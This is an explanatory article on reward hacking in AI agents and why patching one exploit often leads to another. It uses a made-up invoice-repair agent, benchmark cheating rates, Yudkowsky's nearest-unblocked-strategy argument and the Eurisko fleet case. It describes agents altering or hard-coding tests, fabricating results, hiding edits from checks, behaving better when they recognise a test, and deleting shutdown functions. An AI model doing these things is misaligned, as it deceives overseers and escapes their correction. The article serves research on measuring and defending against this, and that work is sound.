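# Defences against proxy gaming when blocked exploits are replaced by new ones

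## Proxies, exploits and what can happen after a fix

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score on some measure without doing what the people who chose the measure wanted. Some researchers prefer to call this "specification gaming" or "proxy gaming". Developers who catch a system doing it usually block the particular trick it used. The system may then do the work as intended, or it may find a different trick, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

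### Reinforcement learning and proxies

Proxy gaming arises mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task. The system, or agent, takes actions in an environment, such as a game or a computer with files on it, and a program called the reward function scores the result with a number. Over many thousands of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a language model, one attempt may be a long programming job with hundreds of commands, and the reward may be a single number at the end. The designers' intentions affect training only through the reward. If one attempt solves the task and another exploits a flaw in the grader, and both get the same reward, the algorithm does not favour the honest one.

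The score used in training is nearly always a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the intended objective. The intended objective is what the designers actually want done. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Designers accept proxies because nobody can carefully review a million attempts. Where they can measure the intended objective at all, they use a fuller test that is kept out of training, such as a human review or a second, hidden set of unit tests.

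Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general form of the problem. Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The mechanism doesn't depend on AI. When people write programs without thinking about the tests, the programs that pass tend to be the ones that work properly, so the tests are informative. A search for programs that pass the tests will also find some that pass for other reasons, and a harder search will find more of them. The search therefore produces a different population of programs from the one in which passing the tests went along with working properly.

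The usual example of proxy gaming is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so it seemed reasonable to assume that an agent trained to earn points would complete the course. Instead, the agent found three targets that kept reappearing and drove in circles through them, scoring well without ever finishing the race. Anyone watching could see within ten seconds that something was wrong, which makes this failure easier to spot than most. A reviewer may need an hour to notice the same kind of failure in a large piece of software.

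Proxy gaming can occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models that learned to spot pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The models picked up on which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Current agents can also reason their way to an exploit in the middle of a task. According to Rogero, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. The rationale often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

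Many researchers call this cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit, by acting outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI uses the term without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

### A coding agent and its exploit routes

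In an invented example, a coding agent, meaning a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, must repair a program that adds up customer invoices, make it faster and record the timings in a results file. A scoring program awards a pass if the agent's last run of the unit tests shows no failures and the results file shows a speed-up. That pass is the proxy for the intended objective, which is a program that totals any invoice correctly and actually runs faster.

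The agent can of course solve the task. It also has three exploit routes, distinct ways of gaming the proxy:

- It can alter the tests, by deleting the one that fails or by changing the answer that the test expects.
- It can hard-code the expected answers, so that the program recognises the handful of invoices in the tests and prints a stored total for each. Every other invoice still comes out wrong.
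- It can invent the results file, filling it with plausible timings for a measurement it never made.

An agent can use several of these routes in one attempt, or it might repair the program honestly and still make up the timings. The total exploit rate therefore counts each attempt once, however many routes it uses. A clean success is a completed task in which nobody has detected an exploit, so some clean successes may contain undetected ones.

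Real agents do all of this or something close to it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark of programming problems in which agents can easily hard-code test cases or edit the test files. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, although it had deleted one of them after failing to convert it.

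### Four outcomes of blocking one exploit

Suppose the developers of the invoice agent notice the altered tests and add a check. When the agent submits its work, a script compares the test files with the originals and gives a score of zero if they differ. Similar repairs have a long history. Around 1983, Eurisko, a program that evolved its own rules of thumb, gave its top rating to a rule that did nothing except take credit for other rules' successes. The programmers moved part of the code into a section that the rules couldn't modify.

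With the check in place, the agent may return to honest work. Perhaps it could have repaired the program all along and altered the tests only because that was quicker. If so, repairing the program is now the easiest way to pass, and the agent does it.

Alternatively, another exploit may replace the blocked one. For example, the agent may leave the test files alone but hard-code the answers. This is displacement, in which closing one route increases exploitation through others that remain open. It can happen because the check removes one way of earning the reward but leaves others. In *Every Model Cheats*, when Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on hacking exercises, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% but shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure.

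The same exploit can also continue undetected. The invoice agent might alter the tests, run them, collect its perfect result and restore the original files before submitting its work, so that the comparison finds nothing. Something similar happened in an experiment with evolving computer organisms. The designers wanted to block mutations that sped up reproduction, so they tested each mutant in a separate environment and vetoed the fast ones. Organisms evolved that recognised the test environment and held off reproducing there. After the designers removed the cues that these organisms relied on, new ones appeared that held off reproducing at random, which sometimes got them past the veto.

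Finally, performance may fall. If the agent can't repair the program and has no other exploit available, attempts that used to pass now fail. The lower pass rate is often more accurate than the old one, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the fix did harm. But a badly designed check can also fail legitimate work, as when a rule forbids any change to the test files and some tasks require the agent to add or update tests.

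Some made-up figures for 100 attempts show how little the developers learn from the check alone. The "before" row assumes they ran the comparison on old attempts without penalising anyone.

| | Altered tests, found by the check | Altered tests, missed by the check | Other exploits | Honest passes | Failures | Recorded passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
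| Honest work returns | 0 | 0 | 10 | 65 | 25 | 75 |
| Another exploit replaces it | 0 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 25 | 75 |
| The exploit continues undetected | 0 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 75 |
| Performance falls | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The measured rate of the blocked exploit drops from 30 to zero whichever outcome occurs. The zero means only that the check no longer finds altered tests at hand-in, so developers can't tell from it what the agent did in the 30 attempts that would otherwise have used the exploit. The pass rate does show a fall in performance, but it is 75 for each of the other outcomes. Counting clean successes doesn't help either if the file comparison is the only detector, because every undetected exploit then counts as clean. The developers would record 75 clean successes whether there were 65 honest passes or only 40.

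The developers could learn more by running each finished program on a few hundred invoices that the agent never saw. Hard-coded programs would fail, and so would broken programs that passed only because the agent altered the tests. This would distinguish a return to honest work from these two exploits, but it would not show which exploit the agent had used. It would also miss invented timings, since a program can total invoices correctly even when the timings in its results file are made up. Real fixes will tend to produce mixtures, with some attempts becoming honest and others moving to a new exploit.

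### How common reward hacking is in late 2026

How often AI agents cheat depends heavily on the model, and perhaps as heavily on the test. The newest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. For reward hacking, it reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

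Faisal (2026) reports more of the tracker's results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run that counted as cheating, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

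The uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models means little, but the difference between 4% and 50% is meaningful. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The low figures for OpenAI are recent. Rogero (September 2026) reports that in June the evaluation group METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same software tasks. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more in general. In two comparisons they mostly did, each with a different developer's models as the exception, and another comparison showed the opposite. Rates for earlier models looked milder on at least one test, where Thaman measured between 0% and 13.9% across 13 of them. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI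 model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in AISI's tests on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Because the tasks differ, neither result can be combined with Gray Swan's to show a trend.

HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark that puts tempting shortcuts in an agent's way, shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated on it about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two tie on Gray Swan's scenarios. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single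 environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate on any test that a model can recognise as a test may understate how often the model cheats elsewhere.

Instructions and teammates' behaviour also affect whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on groups of agents built from six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

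Figures from ordinary use are scarcer. Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring, such as merging code without authorisation, in about 2% (the two groups may overlap). These figures exclude milder cases, and neither behaviour is quite the same as gaming a test.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models seem to cheat on a few per cent of everyday tasks, and much more often where a shortcut is tempting or other agents are already taking it. Several competing models cheat in a fifth to a half of runs, or more. Even a 1% rate deserves attention during training, because each successful exploit earns reward, and the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

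## Why closing one exploit leaves others

After one exploit is blocked, another can replace it because the fix usually doesn't change the scoring that made the first one attractive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, stated the general argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article about a problem he expected in advanced AI.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a system chooses X because X scores best on its criterion. The programmers dislike X, so they add a penalty that they think covers it. The system now chooses the best option that the penalty misses. This will often be a close variant of X, since whatever made X score well probably makes similar options score well too.

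Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, it considers more options and plans to give people heroin. The programmers catch the plan and subtract 100 points for administering heroin, so the AI, now slightly smarter, plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They extend the penalty to any psychoactive drug the AI might force on people, and it plans to have a separate machine administer the drug. When they rule out machines, it plans to pay humans, and when they rule that out too, it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. They penalise that as well, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. The problem seems solved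 until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit, when it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

The programmers in this story are very lucky, because they see every plan before the AI acts on it, and for a long time the AI lets them change its goals. Even so, each fix lasts only until the AI can think of a new exploit. The AI behaves well until then, so a period of good behaviour after a fix is weak evidence that the fix will last.

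The argument rests on three premises:

- The system is searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, so that when one option is unavailable it may come upon another that satisfies the same criterion.
- The domain is rich, meaning that it contains too many similar options for the programmers to be sure they have described them all.
- The programmers can't give the system an exact definition of what they value in that domain.

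A system can search for high-scoring behaviour without making plans. Reinforcement learning is itself such a search, and a model that reasons through its task can also search within a single attempt. But these searches are incomplete. Training can only reward behaviour that occurs, so an exploit the agent never tries has no influence on it. Language models also keep habits from earlier training, and may do honest work where cheating would score higher. The newest OpenAI models rarely cheat in Gray Swan's tests, which would be hard to explain if every model took the best-scoring option available.

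A developer who rewards a coding agent for passing unit tests, and then adds a check for altered test files, has built something very close to "maximise this, but not by these bad methods". Paul, a commenter on Yudkowsky's article, thought this design was so obviously doomed that reasonable people would be working on others, so he doubted that the article's premise would matter much. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced systems would end up maximising something over a rich space anyway, and the example of coding agents supports his view on this point.

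A domain's richness depends on what the system can do. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can inspect the other eight and confirm that none of them works like the centre. Nobody can check every option open to an agent with a command line. To stop the invoice agent from faking its test results, the developers would have to anticipate edits to the test files, the program that runs the tests, and any library the tests load, as well as changes that the agent reverses before it hands in its work. Yudkowsky suggests listing what the system may do and forbidding everything else. A rule that the invoice agent may edit only the invoice program would protect even files the developers hadn't thought of. It wouldn't stop hard-coding, because that happens inside the one file the agent has to edit.

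A chess program has a complete definition of a won position, so nobody needs to keep patching its objective, even though human players can't always tell which moves are winning. Human happiness is at the other extreme, with no such definition. The invoice task is somewhere in between, so it would be wrong to treat it like happiness.

The developers know what a correct total is, and they could measure the running time themselves. Their difficulty is mostly the effort that checking takes, which they can reduce. For qualities such as readable code, they also lack an exact definition.

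### Patch resistance

A companion article, *Patch resistant*, calls problems of this kind patch-resistant, meaning that most simple fixes will just make them reappear somewhere else. They may still have a solution. An earlier wording on LessWrong made the label depend on what people currently know how to do. For example, someone might believe that a goal system covering everything people value would end the cycle of patches, but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

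Some unwanted behaviour resists patching because it is useful for almost any goal. Programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and it deletes the function because it can achieve more if it keeps running. They penalise the deletion, and it writes code that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, and it builds another agent to continue its work. An agent that disables the script comparing its test files would be doing something similar, since escaping a check helps with almost any task where the check can lower its score.

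Patch resistance can also arise because the programmers' intention is complicated and the goal they specify is simple. Suppose an AI that maximises smiling proposes pinning people's lips into smiles. If the programmers change the goal to the brain states behind smiling, it proposes heroin. If they then exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that produce natural opiates. Each simple goal is maximised by something the programmers did not intend. The criterion "the tests pass and the file shows a speed-up" has the same defect.

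Researchers have sometimes ended repeated patching by finding a better way to represent the problem. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules saying that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has been an earthquake. They had to keep adding special cases until causal models expressed the pattern compactly. *Patch resistant* argues that human values may have no such compact description, but narrower tasks sometimes do. For example, testing on unseen invoices would catch wrong totals however the agent produced them.

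### Learning the pattern behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that a system might learn from its patches as well as obey them. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they then forbid breaking blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases, one colour at a time. The robot would do better to treat the patches as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases. Even the white-vase rule requires some learning, because the robot has to apply it in every room and every kind of light.

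Armstrong hoped that a system could make much wider inferences, such as working out that it shouldn't imprison small children from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people. Armstrong left open whether this was possible, and didn't resolve the worry that the system might learn to manipulate the person giving the patches.

One commenter on the post argued that neural networks tend towards simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation may be that the rewards come from the button. A third thought the patches were unrealistically narrow, since a child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase doesn't conclude that it's fine to break the other vases.

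The invoice agent shows why the reply about simplicity matters. Rules against altering tests, hard-coding answers and inventing timings follow from both "do the work and report it truthfully" and "avoid whatever the checks detect". An agent following either rule would avoid every exploit that the checks catch, so the penalties alone can't teach it which one the developers meant. When an exploit goes undetected, an agent following the second rule earns more reward. A model that already has some idea of cheating from its earlier training may generalise better, which would help to explain why Kouremetis's plain instruction not to cheat worked as well as it did.

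Assistance games, a research programme associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, give a system the goal of satisfying a person's preferences, which it must infer from what that person does. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a babysitting robot must maximise a mother's utility without knowing what she values. When she barricades the door and screams at it not to take the children to the park, it takes this as evidence about what she wants. Training that only lowers an agent's score for altering files gives it much less evidence about what people want.

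### Eurisko and the fleet rules

Another comment on Armstrong's post described a real case involving Eurisko, the same program whose programmers had to protect part of its code from its own rules. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, used it to design a fleet for a 1981 war-game tournament. Entrants built fleets under many published constraints and then fought one another. Most brought about 20 large ships, each with a huge gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships but destroyed the entire enemy fleet, and it won the tournament.

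The rules were a proxy for naval warfare, and Eurisko's designs exploited the differences between the two. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The rules also required each fleet to keep some tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, which swapped places with damaged ships at the front.

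The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Swapping places became slower, and a ban on repairing damaged ships removed most of the value of a tiny ship that opponents could hardly ever hit. But *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) reports that the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One was a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. The 1982 fleet also won. According to LessWrong's history of the program, the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed to stay away.

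The case differs from Yudkowsky's argument in two ways. First, the replacement didn't closely resemble the original. Most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were fast and had no armour. General knowledge carried over, such as the rule of thumb that nearly extreme designs do well in this game. A developer who looks only for close variants of a blocked exploit could miss a replacement like that. Second, the rule changes created some of the new loopholes, whereas the options in the happiness example were available before the programmers added any penalties.

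Lenat helped Eurisko win at Traveller TCS. He reviewed its work after every 12 hours or so of running time, removed bad rules and rewarded good ones, and gave himself 60% of the credit. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even this split overstates the program's part, and that Lenat probably won with Eurisko as a tool. The win is therefore poor evidence of what a machine could do unaided in 1981, but it is still a fair example of what happens when rule-makers patch a complicated rulebook against someone who keeps searching it for exploits.

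### The invoice agent's choices

Suppose the invoice agent's average proxy score is 1.00 when it alters the tests, 0.95 when it hard-codes the answers, 0.90 when it invents the results file, and 0.70 when it works honestly. The honest score is lower because the agent sometimes fails to repair the program or make it faster.

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option starts by altering the tests. If the developers make that impossible, it hard-codes the answers and scores 0.95. If they block that too, it fabricates the results file and scores 0.90. It does honest work only after they have blocked all three exploits. Its total exploit rate stays at 100% until then, so the rate doesn't show the progress made by the first two fixes. The order of the fixes doesn't change the final result, because the agent keeps cheating as long as any available exploit scores more than the 0.70 it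 would get for honest work.

The developers don't have to make an exploit impossible if they can catch it often enough. Suppose they detect hard-coding with probability *d*, and a caught attempt scores zero. Hard-coding then scores 0.95 × (1 − *d*) on average, which falls below 0.70 when *d* is greater than 1 − 0.70/0.95, or about 26%.

Penalising caught attempts lowers the detection rate needed for honest work to score higher than an exploit. If a caught attempt scores −*P* instead of zero, hard-coding scores 0.95 × (1 − *d*) − *P* × *d* on average, and honest work scores higher when *d* is greater than 0.25/(0.95 + *P*). The table gives this threshold for each exploit.

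| Exploit route | Score if never caught | Caught exploit scores 0 | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the tests | 1.00 | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Hard-coding the answers | 0.95 | 26% | 17% | 13% | 4% |
| Inventing the results file | 0.90 | 22% | 14% | 11% | 3% |

A penalty of 5 works only on exploits that the developers can detect, though for those, catching roughly one in 20 would be enough. If the developers never check the results file, inventing its contents is still worth 0.90, however severe the penalty. An agent may also find a version of an exploit that the detector misses, such as restoring the test files before it submits, and that version counts as a new route with a detection rate of zero.

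Large penalties also make false alarms do more harm. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts and the penalty is 5, honest work is worth 0.98 × 0.70 − 0.02 × 5, or about 0.59, so the detection rate needed to deter hard-coding rises from 4% to 6%. With a penalty of 50, honest work would average about −0.31, and the agent would do better to submit nothing, assuming an empty submission scores zero.

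Reinforcement learning shifts a real agent's behaviour gradually and from limited samples, so a small difference in average score between two strategies may take a long time to change what the agent does. The thresholds show which way training pushes an agent, but they can't be used to predict how often it will cheat at a given moment.

### Formal models of incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a related result about proxies that omit something people value. In their model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, but a robot optimises a proxy that increases with only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum, and the robot raises the proxy as high as it can.

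If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

This may not be disastrous, because the minimum might be tolerable. A stronger theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility falls below any chosen level. The states that are both feasible and at least reasonably good must form a bounded region, which means that a state far enough away in any direction is either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum. Diminishing returns to each attribute, along with some technical assumptions, guarantee that the region is bounded.

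Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that none can go below zero. A balanced system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system maximises it by scoring about 7.1 on each and zero on the others. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while overall utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

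The theorem applies to any proxy that omits at least one attribute, so designers who notice the lack of diversity and add it to the proxy will still lose well-being in the end. This resembles displacement, but the robot in the model doesn't cheat. It really does raise revenue, whereas an agent that invents its timings has made nothing faster. The result also concerns optimisation taken to its limit. In the recommendation example, utility rises for a while before it falls, so developers who stop early may end up with higher utility than they started with.

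Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy tracks utility exactly, although they admit that this is hard to do without a list of the attributes. People can also keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Repeated patching can therefore work in theory, but only if people can see the true state of the world at each update, which developers can't do while an exploit goes undetected.

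Even a small error in the proxy can have a large effect. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a long wait afterwards. If the proxy also gives the intermediate state a twentieth of that reward, and the wait is long enough, the agent earns the most proxy reward by staying there forever. A fix that leaves a little reward for the wrong behaviour may therefore leave that behaviour largely unchanged.

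*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in employment contracts, where workers divide their effort between tasks and some tasks are easier to measure than others. In the simplest version, an hour on any task is equally tiring, and the worker will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. A teacher on a fixed wage might then divide that time sensibly between exam preparation and encouraging curiosity. If the school starts paying for exam results, only exam preparation earns extra money, so the teacher puts all the effort into it.

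When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the other task well. AI developers can't copy this directly, because a fixed wage would mean giving every attempt the same reward, and reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. The nearest equivalent is probably to train less hard on the proxy. The contract model still suggests that measuring one part of a job better can make the whole job worse, so the invoice developers have reason to be careful about rewarding speed heavily if they can't check correctness well.

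### The Whac-A-Mole dilemma in image classifiers

Image-recognition researchers met a version of this problem before coding agents were common. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied shortcuts, features that predict the right label in training but not elsewhere. Earlier methods were designed for image sets with one shortcut. Li and colleagues built test sets with several, including UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object are clues to the type of car. They found that making a model rely less on one shortcut could make it rely more on another, and proposed a method for reducing reliance on several at once.

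*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified linear classifier. Each cue in an image has a strength, and the classifier is right when the cues pointing to the correct label outweigh the others. Suppose a bird's shape has strength 1, the background 3 and a watermark 2. If the background is helpful and the watermark misleading, the total is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and the classifier gets the image right. If retraining removes the background's influence, the total drops to 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier gets the same image wrong. When the background and watermark both mislead, the same retraining raises the total from −4 to −1, which is still too low to get the image right. Under the model's assumptions, accuracy on the worst group of images never falls as developers remove more shortcuts, though it can fall on other groups.

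Alavi saw the same pattern in photographs of birds with artificial backgrounds and watermarks. When the model no longer relied on the background, its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but rose from 66.5% to 93.4% on the worst group. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

In the linear model, the watermark has no more influence after the fix than before it. The fix just stopped the background from outweighing it. A similar effect could mislead the invoice developers. If the agent often hard-coded answers and altered a test in the same attempt, and the developers recorded only the altered tests, hard-coding would seem to appear after the fix when it had been there all along. An image classifier also doesn't look for new shortcuts as an agent can, so these results are weak evidence of how often agents replace one exploit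 with another. Experiments that close one exploit and count the others provide better evidence.

### When one fix is enough

A single fix can work when an agent has few ways to cheat. If the invoice agent could cheat only by altering the tests, making the files read-only would leave honest work as its best option. Developers can sometimes make a single fix sufficient by giving an agent fewer tools or by choosing a fix that blocks many exploits at once. Unlike the tic-tac-toe programmer, though, developers of coding agents usually can't be certain that no exploits remain, even after a careful search.

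One fix can also be enough when the remaining exploits are hard to find. Suppose an agent stumbles on a certain exploit once in 10,000 attempts. In a run of 1,000 attempts, there is less than a 10% chance that it finds the exploit at all. In a run of a million, it will find the exploit about 100 times, and training can reinforce the exploit each time. A fix that worked in a small experiment may therefore fail in a longer run, or with a more capable model that can work out the exploit by reasoning, much as the happiness AI got around each penalty as it became more capable.

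The remaining possibility is that honest work is easier than the exploits still open. If better training raised the invoice agent's honest score from 0.70 to 0.96, blocking test alteration would be enough, because hard-coding earns only 0.95. Alavi similarly proves that the linear classifier gets every group of images right once the genuine feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. Honest work can lose this advantage on harder tasks, where agents tend to cheat more. If the honest score fell to 0.40, the developers would have to catch 58% of hard-coded attempts to make honest work the better choice, compared with 26% at 0.70.

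## Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Whether one fix is enough depends on which exploits remain and how well the agent can do the task without exploits. Developers seldom know either beforehand, so they have to test. If they choose the standard of success after seeing the results, the test means little, because some metric will nearly always have improved. They should write down a standard before testing, and it should be more specific than "the defence works".

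### Three hypotheses

The claim that a fix works could mean that it closes the targeted route, lowers the total exploit rate, or raises clean success. These are separate hypotheses, and each needs its own measure, comparison group, margin, and a result that would refute it.

| Hypothesis | Measure | Comparison group | Margin | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix closes the targeted route | Share of attempts using that route, including disguised versions | Agents trained without the fix, which must be using the route | The highest remaining rate the developers would tolerate | A rate clearly above that limit |
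| The fix lowers the total exploit rate | Share of attempts using any exploit, each attempt counted once | Agents trained without the fix, with the same detectors recording their behaviour | The smallest fall that would justify the fix | A fall clearly smaller than that |
| The fix raises clean success | Share of all attempts that complete the task with no exploit detected | Agents trained without the fix, on the same tasks | The smallest rise worth having | A rise clearly smaller than that |

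"Clearly" refers to statistical uncertainty. Suppose the developers want the total exploit rate to fall by at least 10 percentage points and calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of reductions compatible with their data. An interval from 12 to 20 points supports the hypothesis, while one from 1 to 7 refutes it, even though the rate did fall. If the interval runs from −2 to 14, they need more data.

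Comparing one agent before and after the fix takes less compute than training a second group, but reward hacking often grows with more training, so the agent may cheat more after the fix simply because it has trained for longer. Comparing two groups that start from the same model and differ only in the fix avoids this problem. Each group should include several training runs, since runs with identical settings can turn out quite differently.

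Clean success has to be measured as a share of all attempts. In the earlier made-up figures for the invoice agent, 40 of the 80 recorded passes were honest before the fix. In the case where performance fell after the fix, 40 of the 50 recorded passes were honest. The honest share of passes rose from 50% to 80%, but the agent did no more honest work than before.

The developers must also decide whether to define an exploit by what the agent does or by the result. An agent might edit a test and then still repair the program correctly. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts this as reward hacking because its policy forbids the edit whatever the result. Someone who cares only about working programs might not count it. Either choice is reasonable, but switching between them after the experiment can change the conclusion about whether the defence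 worked.

### How a fix can close a route and still fail

The total exploit rate may hardly change if the agent moves to other exploits. In the earlier figures for displacement, it fell only from 40% to 35%. Even if the total exploit rate falls a lot, clean success may not change, because the agent may be unable to do the work honestly. Clean success may also rise while exploitation gets worse. For example, if training leaves fewer attempts unfinished, honest passes could rise from 40 to 50 and exploits from 40 to 45.

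The number of flaws developers remove from a grader is also a poor guide to the result. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny neural network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. The network's final accuracy was 97.4% when every problem had a different wrong answer, but averaged 84.0% when all 64 shared the same one, although the grader made the same number of errors. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Pairs of patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The network is far simpler than a coding agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

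Sometimes a leak inflates the score without doing much harm to the underlying skill. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in reinforcement learning, lists an experiment in which faulty unit tests added 8.37 points to the training reward, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. Repairing the tests in such a case makes the score more accurate but is unlikely to produce better programs.

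### Replacing a gamed metric with a substitute

Developers may stop patching a metric and replace it. For example, they could stop rewarding the invoice agent for passing visible tests and have a language model read and score each program instead. The new score is another proxy, and the agent may learn to write programs that score well without working correctly.

To say when a substitute has failed, it helps to have an exact definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it relative to a "base policy". A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions, and Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, calls the same thing a reference policy: the behaviour that the designers had in mind, or had data on, when they chose the proxy. The definition has two parts:

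- The proxy is positively correlated with the true objective over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy.
- A policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does.

Let *R* be the true reward, π₀ the reference policy, π the optimised policy, and *J*(π, *R*) the average true reward that π earns, with later rewards discounted. If the proxy correlates positively with *R* under π₀, reward hacking occurs when *J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π₀, *R*).

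The correlation requirement excludes measures that were never reasonable proxies. An agent that maximises the exact opposite of what people want will do badly, but it hasn't gamed a proxy. The comparison with the reference policy sets a threshold, so a merely disappointing result doesn't count as hacking.

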